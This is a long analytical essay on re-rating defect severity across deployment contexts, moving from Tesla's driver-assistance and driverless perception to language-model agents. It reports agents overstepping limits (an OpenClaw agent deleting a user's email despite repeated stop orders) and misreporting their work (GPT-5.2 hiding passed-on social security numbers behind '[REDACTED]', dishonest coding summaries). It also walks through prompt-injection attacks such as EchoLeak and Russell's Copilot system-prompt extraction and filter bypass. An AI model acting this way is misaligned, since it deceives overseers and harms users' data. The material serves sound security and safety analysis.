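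The last question matters because it is hard to judge risk from nine crashes without knowing the distance driven. NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. It asked about Tesla's public claims too, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch closely in fog. The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026.

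The defect is alleged only in Tesla's supervised product, which is said to fail to detect poor visibility "and to warn the driver appropriately". Tesla could fix that with an earlier, louder alarm, but this would not help a car with no driver. Tesla already runs such cars. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) gives NHTSA's estimate of about 1,000 vehicles for the fleet named in a petition about speeding. According to Techdirt, NHTSA is also investigating whether the Cybercab, which Tesla designed without a steering wheel or pedals and has deployed in Austin, meets federal safety standards.

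The best-known changes Tesla made for its driverless service were to the deployment context. When it launched the service in Austin in June 2025, it limited the cars to part of the city, put an employee in the front passenger seat and warned customers that bad weather might interrupt rides. It later began running some cars without the employee. These measures are sensible because limiting where and in what weather the cars drive reduces how often defects are triggered, and an employee on board can catch some errors. Tesla has published much less about how perception in these cars differs from the version owners use, or how well the cars recognise fog and glare.

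Even a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars can matter beside 3.2 million supervised ones. If drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 misses, 1,000 driverless cars have as many uncaught misses as a million supervised cars, assuming each car drives the same number of hours.

### Errors that drivers hide

Companies with large supervised fleets often point to their safety records. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that such records pass through a "human filter". Drivers correct the system's errors before they cause a crash, so those errors may not appear as failures. Drivers also avoid trouble, for example by switching the system off in heavy fog. The record then contains few hours in such conditions, which a driverless car might have to face.

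Suppose a perception system misses a hazard once in 10,000 hours and drivers catch 99.9% of these misses. Over 10 million hours, the system makes 1,000 misses, and drivers prevent all but one from causing a crash. An analyst who counted only crashes would underestimate the risk of driving without supervision by a factor of 1,000.

The other 999 misses should appear in the data as driver takeovers, but they are hard to find. If drivers also took over once every 10 hours because they were impatient or wanted to change lanes, the record would contain a million of these unrelated takeovers, about 1,000 for each miss. As with an automatic brake, engineers would have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. This is especially uncertain when the driver brakes before the system would normally have reacted. Even crashes can be hard to find. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in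 its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting.

The example's assumption that drivers catch 99.9% of misses is probably optimistic. A person who used the system for an hour a day would meet one miss in about 27 years, and few people stay alert that long for something so rare. Fog and low sun also impair both the cameras and the driver's vision. If drivers caught only 90% of misses, removing them would make the system 10 times more dangerous instead of 1,000 times, but the supervised system would already have been 100 times more dangerous than its makers believed.

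### The case for reuse

A company can still reasonably reuse its driver-assistance perception system in driverless cars. A separate system would have new errors and a short track record. Millions of cars with driver assistance also encounter rare objects and odd junctions that a small test fleet would take decades to find. Once engineers correct an error, they can send the fix to both supervised and driverless cars.

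Mobileye has long planned its driver-assistance products with driverless cars in mind. In a presentation, Mobileye (2018) described how ordinary cars from BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen would gather data for its maps, which also supported its work on driverless cars. The company conceded that sensing alone could not find the drivable path reliably enough for safe hands-free driving, so it used the map as well.

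For driverless cars, Mobileye's published design adds a second perception system. One system uses only cameras, much like the company's supervised product, and the other uses radar and lidar. Each is meant to be able to drive the car by itself. Mobileye calls this "True Redundancy" and argues that it greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. If the two systems fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. A combined rate of one failure in a billion hours would then require each system to fail no more than about once in 31,600 hours, the square root of a billion.

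ISO 26262 similarly lets engineers split a level D requirement between two parts that each meet level B, provided the parts are sufficiently independent. A company could therefore keep its level B camera system and add a second system to make up for the missing driver.

Whether this works depends on how often both systems miss the same thing. With the invented figures from above, and a second system that misses 1 in 1,000 of the hazards the first one has missed, the results are:

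| Who or what backs up the first system | Share of misses uncaught | Uncaught misses |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Nothing | 100% | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| A fully independent second system | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million hours |
| A second system, where 1% of misses defeat both | about 1.1% | 1 in about 910,000 hours |

In the last row, 1% of misses get past both systems for a common reason, and the second system still fails on 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

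uncaught share = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

The car therefore lets through about 11 times as many misses as it did with the driver, even though 99% of the misses behave as the designers hoped. Improving the second system would hardly help, because the common causes would still let one miss through every million hours even if that system never failed on its own.

Two perception systems can fail from the same cause. Thick fog, for example, scatters both visible light and lidar's laser light. Both systems may rely on the same outdated map, or engineers may have trained both with the same labels, which leave out some unusual type of vehicle. Ariane's two navigation units were an extreme case because they shared every failure of this kind. Radar and cameras have much less in common, so a radar that can brake the car on its own is more useful than a second camera.

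Testing for common causes of failure removes most of the reduction in test driving that Mobileye hopes for. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 misses gets past both systems, engineers would need to record about 3,000 misses by the first system and find that the second caught them all. At one miss in 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving, as much as testing the combined system directly. A fleet of 100,000 supervised cars driving an hour a day could supply this in 300 days, which is a strong argument for reuse, but those cars would need the second system too. With a camera-only fleet of any size, engineers could measure how often the cameras fail but not whether a radar would have failed at the same moment.

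### From missed frames to crashes

So far "a miss" has meant a dangerous one. Detectors are usually tested on single images, where most errors are harmless, so a car maker needs some way to get from one to the other. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, proposed a method that became an early model for this step. For each hazard, they calculate:

crash probability = exposure to the situation × chance of a dangerous run of misses × chance that such a run causes a crash

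In one example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle in a small city at up to 40 km/h. Its lidar detector processes 10 frames a second, and its tracker drops a vehicle only after 9 missed frames in a row. Physics and simulation show that, in the worst case, a crash becomes unavoidable if braking lapses for 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames of an approach that lasts up to 55. Errors about anything else in the scene don't count toward the 14.

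They then tested the detector separately in crowded and uncrowded scenes:

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the vehicle ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting the two by how often crowded scenes occur gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h, so the bound amounts to about one crash in 125 hours. No real car could be allowed on the road at that rate, but the figure is a deliberately pessimistic bound, not an estimate. Nearly 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes. The detector did slightly better in those scenes in the test, and their bound is high only because there were so few images.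 Engineers can therefore use the method to decide which data to collect next. If more crowded images brought the bound for those scenes down to the uncrowded level, the overall result would be about one crash in 1,100 hours.

Salay and colleagues set the last term of the formula to 1, which assumes that every dangerous run of misses ends in a crash. For a supervised car, engineers could instead set it to the share of such runs that drivers fail to catch. When the company removes the driver, they can set the term back to 1 and keep the detector's test results, provided that the driving conditions haven't changed.

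The calculation treats each frame as an independent chance to see the vehicle. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but warn that the detector may miss an unusual one in every frame. If it does so for 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles, the chance of a dangerous run is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the supposed upper bound. The crossing trailer in Florida seems to have been such an object, since the Tesla never identified it during its approach.

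Salay and colleagues published another version in 2022, and later work has addressed parts of the problem. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles published in December 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained components. The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues could provide and update detection rates for each kind of weather if engineers limited its counts to dangerous misses.

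## Chat models given tools and permissions

A chatbot's user has much the same job as the driver of a supervised car. The model writes an answer, and nothing else happens until the user reads it and decides what to do. When a company turns the model into an agent, it connects the model to tools such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser. These tools often run as soon as the model calls them, so the user may see only the result.

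Language models can follow instructions hidden in the text they read, state falsehoods, and lose track of earlier instructions in long sessions. Chatbot users put up with these weaknesses, but all three can be far more serious in an agent. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a failure to refuse can be far more serious in an agent too.

### Prompt injection in a chat window

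A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user adds as a single sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this, in which an attacker writes an instruction into a web page or an email and a model that reads the text obeys it.

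Suppose a model can only reply to its user and reads only what that user enters. An outsider's instruction can reach it only if the user pastes it in, so the trigger rate is close to zero. The user can still talk the model into saying something it shouldn't, but Willison calls that jailbreaking and treats it as a different problem. If the user does paste in an article with a hidden instruction, the model may write a strange summary. Even if the user doesn't notice, the damage is limited, because the model has no access to secrets and no way to send them to anyone. An engineer could fairly grade the defect as minor.

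### The lethal trifecta

That grade no longer applies once an agent can read private data, takes in text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker then only has to place an instruction where the agent will read it, telling it to fetch something private and send it out.

Giving a chat model tools and permissions makes all three terms of the formula worse. The defect is triggered more often because the model reads untrusted text, and past experience is a poor guide to the new rate because attackers decide how often to try. Each failure can do more harm because the model has access to private data and a way to send it out. More failures also go uncaught, since few users watch every tool call.

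Data theft requires an assistant that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out. A team that adds these abilities one at a time may see little change in risk until it adds the last one, which can look trivial. An email assistant has the first two as soon as it can read a mailbox, because anyone can send it a message. Willison points out that almost any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image. Letting the assistant show pictures in its answers could therefore turn a minor defect into a critical one.

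Filters that try to detect injected instructions only partly solve the problem. Willison notes that vendors often advertise catching 95% of attacks, which is too low a rate for web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of at least one succeeding.

Willison lists 17 products in which this kind of theft had worked by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data left by. The models still obeyed injected text, but the changed deployment context made the defect tolerable again. People who connect tools from several suppliers to one agent have no vendor to block these routes for them.

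### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents, had all three abilities. Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an attacker steal data from it by sending a single email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May.

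Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In those attacks, the agent puts private data into the address of a link and the data leaves when the user clicks, but EchoLeak didn't need the click. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack required no login by the attacker and chained several bypasses to get past both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its removal of suspicious links.

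The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, scored 9.3 on CVSS, a ten-point scale for software vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. There was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. An engineer estimating the uncaught share beforehand might have counted on two automatic safeguards and an alert user, but the attack got past both safeguards and gave the user nothing to notice.

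### The Rule of Two and its limits

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's version because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, as well as sending data out.

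Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant in three ways, each reducing a different term of the formula. If the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, the attacker's text never reaches it, which cuts the trigger rate. If it runs in a test environment without sensitive data, a successful attack does little harm. If a person has to approve every message to a new recipient, the uncaught share falls. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

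The security blog mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed the rule as a hard boundary. The rule is appealing because it doesn't depend on how often a model resists an attack, which is hard to measure and can change with every update.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule as marking every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too generous for the pair A and C, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things doesn't need private data to post spam or wreck a public web page. Meta is more careful in writing, where it promises only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. Meta also concedes that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. If they do, the agent has all three properties in practice.

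The rule is also hard to follow without giving up useful features. The email assistant most people want reads mail from strangers, has access to the mailbox and sends replies. Meta admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background tasks where asking for approval would be disruptive.

### How often injections succeed now

Developers have begun to publish how often injections succeed, and the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's account of the model's abilities and risks. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A team that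 saw only the coding result might have concluded that the defect was gone.

These attempts were not independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of succeeding, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. Some of the test scenarios must therefore be easy to attack and others very hard, and someone re-rating the defect would want to know which kind the new deployment resembles.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that injections against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. This is strong evidence that developers can reduce the weakness itself. By the 3/n rule, though, 129 scenarios without a successful injection rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, and only for attacks like those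 tested.

OpenAI tests separately for direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect attacks, which are in material the model receives through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, a 75-fold difference. The two sets of attacks were different, so this doesn't cleanly measure how much risk tools add. But a company that applied a chat product's direct-attack rate to an agent would probably greatly underestimate the risk.

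A low success rate is also less reassuring when attacks are easy to repeat. If an injection worked once in 1,000 attempts, somebody who sent it to 10,000 email assistants could expect the attack to succeed about ten times.

### False statements that lead to actions

When a chatbot states something false, the user can doubt it, but an agent may base its next step on the same statement. A long task also gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If a model makes a false claim in 1 of every 200 steps, as in the invented example of the invoices, a task of 100 steps has about a 39% chance of containing at least one false claim.

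A model with tools can act on a doubtful claim. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave AI models simulated tools for work in six regulated fields, then asked them to do things they should not do. In one run, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play an "evil confidant" who ignored security policies. In its reasoning, the model identified this as a manipulation attempt and resolved to follow proper practice. It then claimed that the tools had their own access controls, which could decide what the user was allowed to see. On that basis, it tried to read four production secrets, including a database password.

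In this run the claim was true because Cartagena and Teixeira had turned on software that blocked forbidden calls. Other runs lacked this software, so the same calls would have succeeded. The uncaught share for this error was therefore 0% with the software and 100% without it. In a chat window, the claim would only have been text for an engineer to correct.

Agents can also make false statements about their own work, which weakens supervision. Cartagena and Teixeira found runs in which GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its written answer while passing the real social security numbers to a tool. A reviewer who read only the answer would have thought the model had withheld the numbers. Digital Applied (2026) cites a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 that measured how honestly coding agents summarise their work. Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary 4.6% of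 the time, and the older Sonnet 4.6 did so 65.2% of the time. In cases like those tested, a manager who relied on the summaries would have had very little oversight of Sonnet 4.6 and much more of Fable 5.

### An instruction lost in a long session

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, an agent program running on her own Mac mini, to sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026), but in her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her agreement.

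In the messages Willison reproduces, Yue told the agent not to do that at 6:01 pm, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its comments said to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete emails".

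Yue's explanation was "compaction". A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that OpenClaw stays within the limit by replacing older parts of a conversation with a summary. By her account, her real inbox was large enough to cause this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. Her diagnosis may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which she said she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and had not worked out whether she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new messages.

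If Yue's explanation is right, the weeks of testing gave no evidence about this defect, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She could have exposed the problem by filling that inbox until the agent had to summarise.

The defect also removed the safeguard against it. In chat, a model that loses an instruction gives a worse answer, and the user repeats the instruction. Yue's main protection was the rule that the agent had to get approval first, which was part of the text the agent lost. Anyone who had estimated the trigger rate and the uncaught share separately would have missed this connection, because the same event raised both. An approval rule works better when it is enforced outside the conversation. If the mail account had let the agent propose deletions but not carry them out, compaction could not have removed that limit.

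Meta's Rule of Two would not have been enough to protect the inbox either, since nobody attacked the agent. An assistant that read mail only from trusted senders would have satisfied the rule and could still have deleted all the mail.

### Whether refusals carry over from chat

Developers mostly use conversations to train models to refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses less often when it has tools, a safety test in chat will underestimate the risk of using it as an agent.

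*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) made an early comparison using BrowserART, a test first released in 2024. The test contains 100 harmful tasks for an agent that uses a web browser, each matched with a chat version. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Agents based on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%, so the problem was not universal. AgentHarm, another test from 2024, measured how fully agents carried out malicious requests. Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% when researchers made the requests without trying to trick it, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). The survey also describes a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused in chat.

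Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used AgentHarm's requests to find out which part of the change matters. They tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and moved from chat to agent in steps. They first added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, then showed the model the relevant tools while telling it to answer in prose, and finally told it to act. The prompt alone made little difference. Showing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, and telling the model to act lowered them further. The share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse changed as follows:

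| Model | Not refused in chat | Not refused with tools | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.2% | 20.6% | about 100 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 70.5% | 22 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.9% | 46.3% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 90.4% | 15 times |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.5% | 32.7% | 6 times |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.8% | 39.3% | 4 times |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.5% | 22.0% | 3 times |
| Ministral-3-8B | 27.5% | 54.6% | 2 times |

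Rodríguez and colleagues report the change in percentage points, which makes gpt-oss-20b look like one of the least affected models, with a fall of about 20 points. But a re-rating depends on the ratio, and by that measure gpt-oss-20b, which looked safest in chat, is the worst affected and would need the largest correction. The exact ratio is uncertain because the chat figure is so small.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that, when tools were present, they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well from a model's internal activity. But a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. The failure therefore lies between detecting harm and refusing, which suggests that developers could fix it by training on tool use. Part of the gap between chat and tool use may come from how they were measured, because the researchers judged chat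 answers with another model but judged tool use by checking for particular calls. Another limit is that they switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could.

Kumar and colleagues had found that adding tools to a chat request, without the rest of the browser agent, made little difference. Both results may be right, since they used dummy tools and tested mostly large commercial models, which they thought had already received safety training for tool calls.

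In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open-weight models each request with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The prompts for the tool version named particular tools, so the two versions differed in wording as well as in access to tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids that problem by using identical prompts, and reports that violations rose from 0% in chat to as much as 85% with tools.

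Command R 7B had the lowest figure from Gupta and colleagues, 10%, because it rarely used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same pattern in larger commercial models, over 17,420 runs. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of misuse attempts, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool call in 74% of those attempts. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. If a company tuned such a model to use its tools more readily, much of its apparent safety could disappear, even if it got no worse at telling which calls are acceptable.

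The instructions given to a model also strongly affect how safely it acts. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a reminder to check authorisation, the share of GPT-5.2's runs that were safe rose from 31% to 73%. With a prompt that encouraged it to use tools, the share fell to 16%. Under that prompt, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden tool call in the same run, so a monitor that read only the text would have recorded those requests as refused. Software that blocked forbidden calls didn't measurably reduce attempts, but it reduced leaks of personal data for all six models.

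Recent commercial models give some reason to think that training can improve agents' refusals. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic found that it also turned down more legitimate ones. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, although its answers to single harmful questions in chat had become slightly worse. These results compare different models, but a team turning its own chatbot into an agent needs to compare the same model with and without tools.

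### Fine-tuning a model for agent work

Companies often fine-tune a model before using it as an agent, which means training it further on examples of the job. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether harmless examples could make a model less safe. They fine-tuned three open models on web browsing and five models, including two commercial ones, on writing code. Llama-3.1-8B became less safe on all four measures of harmful tasks:

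| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless web tasks completed | 2% | 22% |
| Harmful web tasks completed | 24% | 62% |
| Harmful web tasks refused | 32% | 8% |
| Harmful coding tasks completed | 43% | 66% |
| Harmful coding tasks refused | 15% | 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but some of that increase probably came from the models getting better at the tasks. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B completed 14% of the harmful web tasks and refused 3%, so it presumably failed at most of the others. Afterwards it completed 57%, even though it refused more often (13%). A drop in refusals is better evidence of weakened safety training. Refusals fell for all five models in coding, but in web browsing they fell only for Llama and rose slightly for the other two models.

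The cause makes little difference to the severity rating, since an agent that has become competent enough to do harm needs a new rating as much as one that has stopped refusing. The cause matters more for the remedy. When Hahm and colleagues started each of the fine-tuned Llama model's responses with "I can't", the model refused every harmful web task, but its completion rate on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%. They had better results with a program that searched for less blunt openings, which raised refusals substantially and lowered performance on harmless tasks by about 1.8%.

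*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that how much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the kind of training data. Training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tunes that used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on narrower tasks mostly changed harmful compliance by only a few points, though mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Examples of agent work resemble both kinds of data, because they teach the model a particular job and also teach it to do whatever the user asks.

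Chance also affects harmful compliance. Repeating a fine-tune with the same model and data but a different random seed typically changed it by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A company that retrains its agent every month therefore can't rely on last month's refusal test, even if it has changed nothing else.

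## Scoring the same flaw in two settings

After a team measures how often its agent fails, it has to turn the result into a severity rating that other people can use. For security flaws, the industry standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. EchoLeak scored 9.3, which is critical.

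### A base score meant to ignore context

The main part of CVSS is the base score. In version 4.0, an analyst calculates it from eleven fields. Five describe the attack, such as whether it works over the internet and whether it requires action by someone other than the attacker. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the flawed system and in other systems.

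According to the CVSS 3.1 specification, the base score should reflect only qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments" (quoted in Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023). An optional environmental score covers the local context. *SecScore* (2024) explains that an organisation's analysts can replace the base answers with ones that are true of their own systems, and take into account how important the affected system is to them. For example, a supplier might say that a flaw in a chat model does no damage to other systems. A company that lets the model pay invoices could change that answer to "high" and get a higher score.

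CVSS already lets organisations re-rate a flaw for their own environment, but many don't. *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018) calls the base metrics by far the most commonly used in practice. According to *Vulnerability Prioritization* (2022), organisations commonly use the base score alone because they lack the resources to assess so many flaws themselves. In a survey of 196 CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, 55% said they used the optional scores at work, and 70% wanted to be able to adapt the base score. But the 55% includes people who use only the temporal score, which covers changes over time such as the appearance of an exploit, so the share who adjust for their environment may be much smaller. An average assessment took about five minutes, which leaves little time to find out what a component is connected to.

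The base score also depends on context more than its definition suggests. Before the main survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 18 experienced users to score ten flaws. Several fields, including all those for damage, turned out to depend strongly on things such as how people typically install the software. One participant could not tell which data were at risk. This is even harder to tell with a language model, because the data at risk are whatever the customer lets the model access.

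### Microsoft's and Red Hat's scales

Some companies have their own scales for flaws in AI systems. Microsoft's severity table, as it stood in 2024, rates prompt injection by what the attacker achieves with it. Red Hat, which supplies AI models to business customers, rates a flaw according to a technical analysis of the flaw and its type. The two scales agree on some flaws and differ sharply on poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training:

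| What the flaw allows | Microsoft | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data or acting on their behalf, with no click by the user | Critical | Critical, if easy to exploit |
| The same, but the user has to do something | Important | Important |
| Changing only what the model writes | A content issue, assessed separately | Generally an "AI safety" issue, not a vulnerability |
| Poisoning the model | Critical if the model's decisions or output affect other users, low if they affect only the attacker | Low |

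Microsoft's scale comes close to a rule for re-rating a flaw when its setting changes. An injection that only changes a summary has no security rating, but the same injection can become critical if the assistant gains access to a mailbox. Microsoft also counts a required user click as a safeguard, so it rates attacks that need no click, such as EchoLeak, higher.

Red Hat keeps a rating fixed even if somebody later publishes a working exploit. This is reasonable because a supplier doesn't know where each customer will run a model, and a stable rating makes it easier to compare flaws. But a customer who uses the model to approve loans would get a "low" rating for poisoning that Microsoft would rate critical in that situation. Red Hat's rating is best read as a starting point that the customer has to adjust.

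Both companies exclude harmful content from their security scales. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the proposal grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

### The dispute over four Copilot flaws

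In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four problems he had found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had told him that they didn't qualify as vulnerabilities. According to the security company TecnetOne, he used direct and indirect prompt injection to get Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behaviour. He also got around a ban on certain file types by encoding a file as plain text and having it rebuilt inside the session, and he ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

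Microsoft answered that none of this crossed a defined security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and Russell had not gained access to anyone else's data or to higher privileges. That answer is consistent with Microsoft's published rules. Its severity table lists system prompt extraction as "not in scope", and its Copilot bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws, requires reports to demonstrate a qualifying security impact.

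Some experts sided with Microsoft for a different reason, arguing that prompt injection is a known limitation of all language models and not a flaw in one product. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, and he blamed poor checking in Copilot.

Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could prevent the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is harmful. Microsoft responded about harm and left open whether Copilot had a defect. Russell and Microsoft could both be right, because a real, fixable defect can still be minor in its current setting.

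Microsoft's position on system prompts is harder to defend, because its table excludes extracting them, whatever they contain. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, also thinks revealing a system prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself, but it makes exceptions for a prompt that contains sensitive data or that the system relies on to enforce its security rules. If a company put a password in its assistant's prompt, Russell's first finding would become serious.

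The reasons Microsoft gave would also work well as assumptions of use. Running commands is harmless as long as the Linux environment is isolated and the session belongs to one person. A company that connected a similar environment to its internal network would have to rate the flaw again. The company is less likely to do so if the vendor has closed the report as "not a vulnerability", because a flaw with no severity rating may not be on any list a later engineer checks.

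Other injection flaws in Copilot products did qualify. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws that researchers at the security firm Varonis used to extract data. Microsoft scored it 8.8 and fixed it, and the possible damage grows if the user has connected other apps. In *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the security company Tenable rated another injection only "medium". That attack hid the instruction in a file name and didn't work every time. These are different flaws, so context alone doesn't explain the different ratings, but "prompt injection" clearly has no single severity that a team could copy from one product to the next.

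### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has tried to put the deployment context into the number itself. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds points for what the agent can do. Version 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, was apparently still the latest in early December 2026. The formula is:

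score = (base + (10 − base) × factor sum/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total for ten features of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point:

| Factor | The agent gets a full point if it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases or cloud services |
| Language | plans and runs tools directly from natural-language prompts |
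| Context | bases its own decisions on broad signals from its environment |
| Non-determinism | behaves very differently on the same input, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | leaves too little trace for anyone to explain its actions |
| Persistence | keeps memories from one session to the next |
| Identity | can take on new roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | works with other agents in complex arrangements |
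| Self-modification | can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

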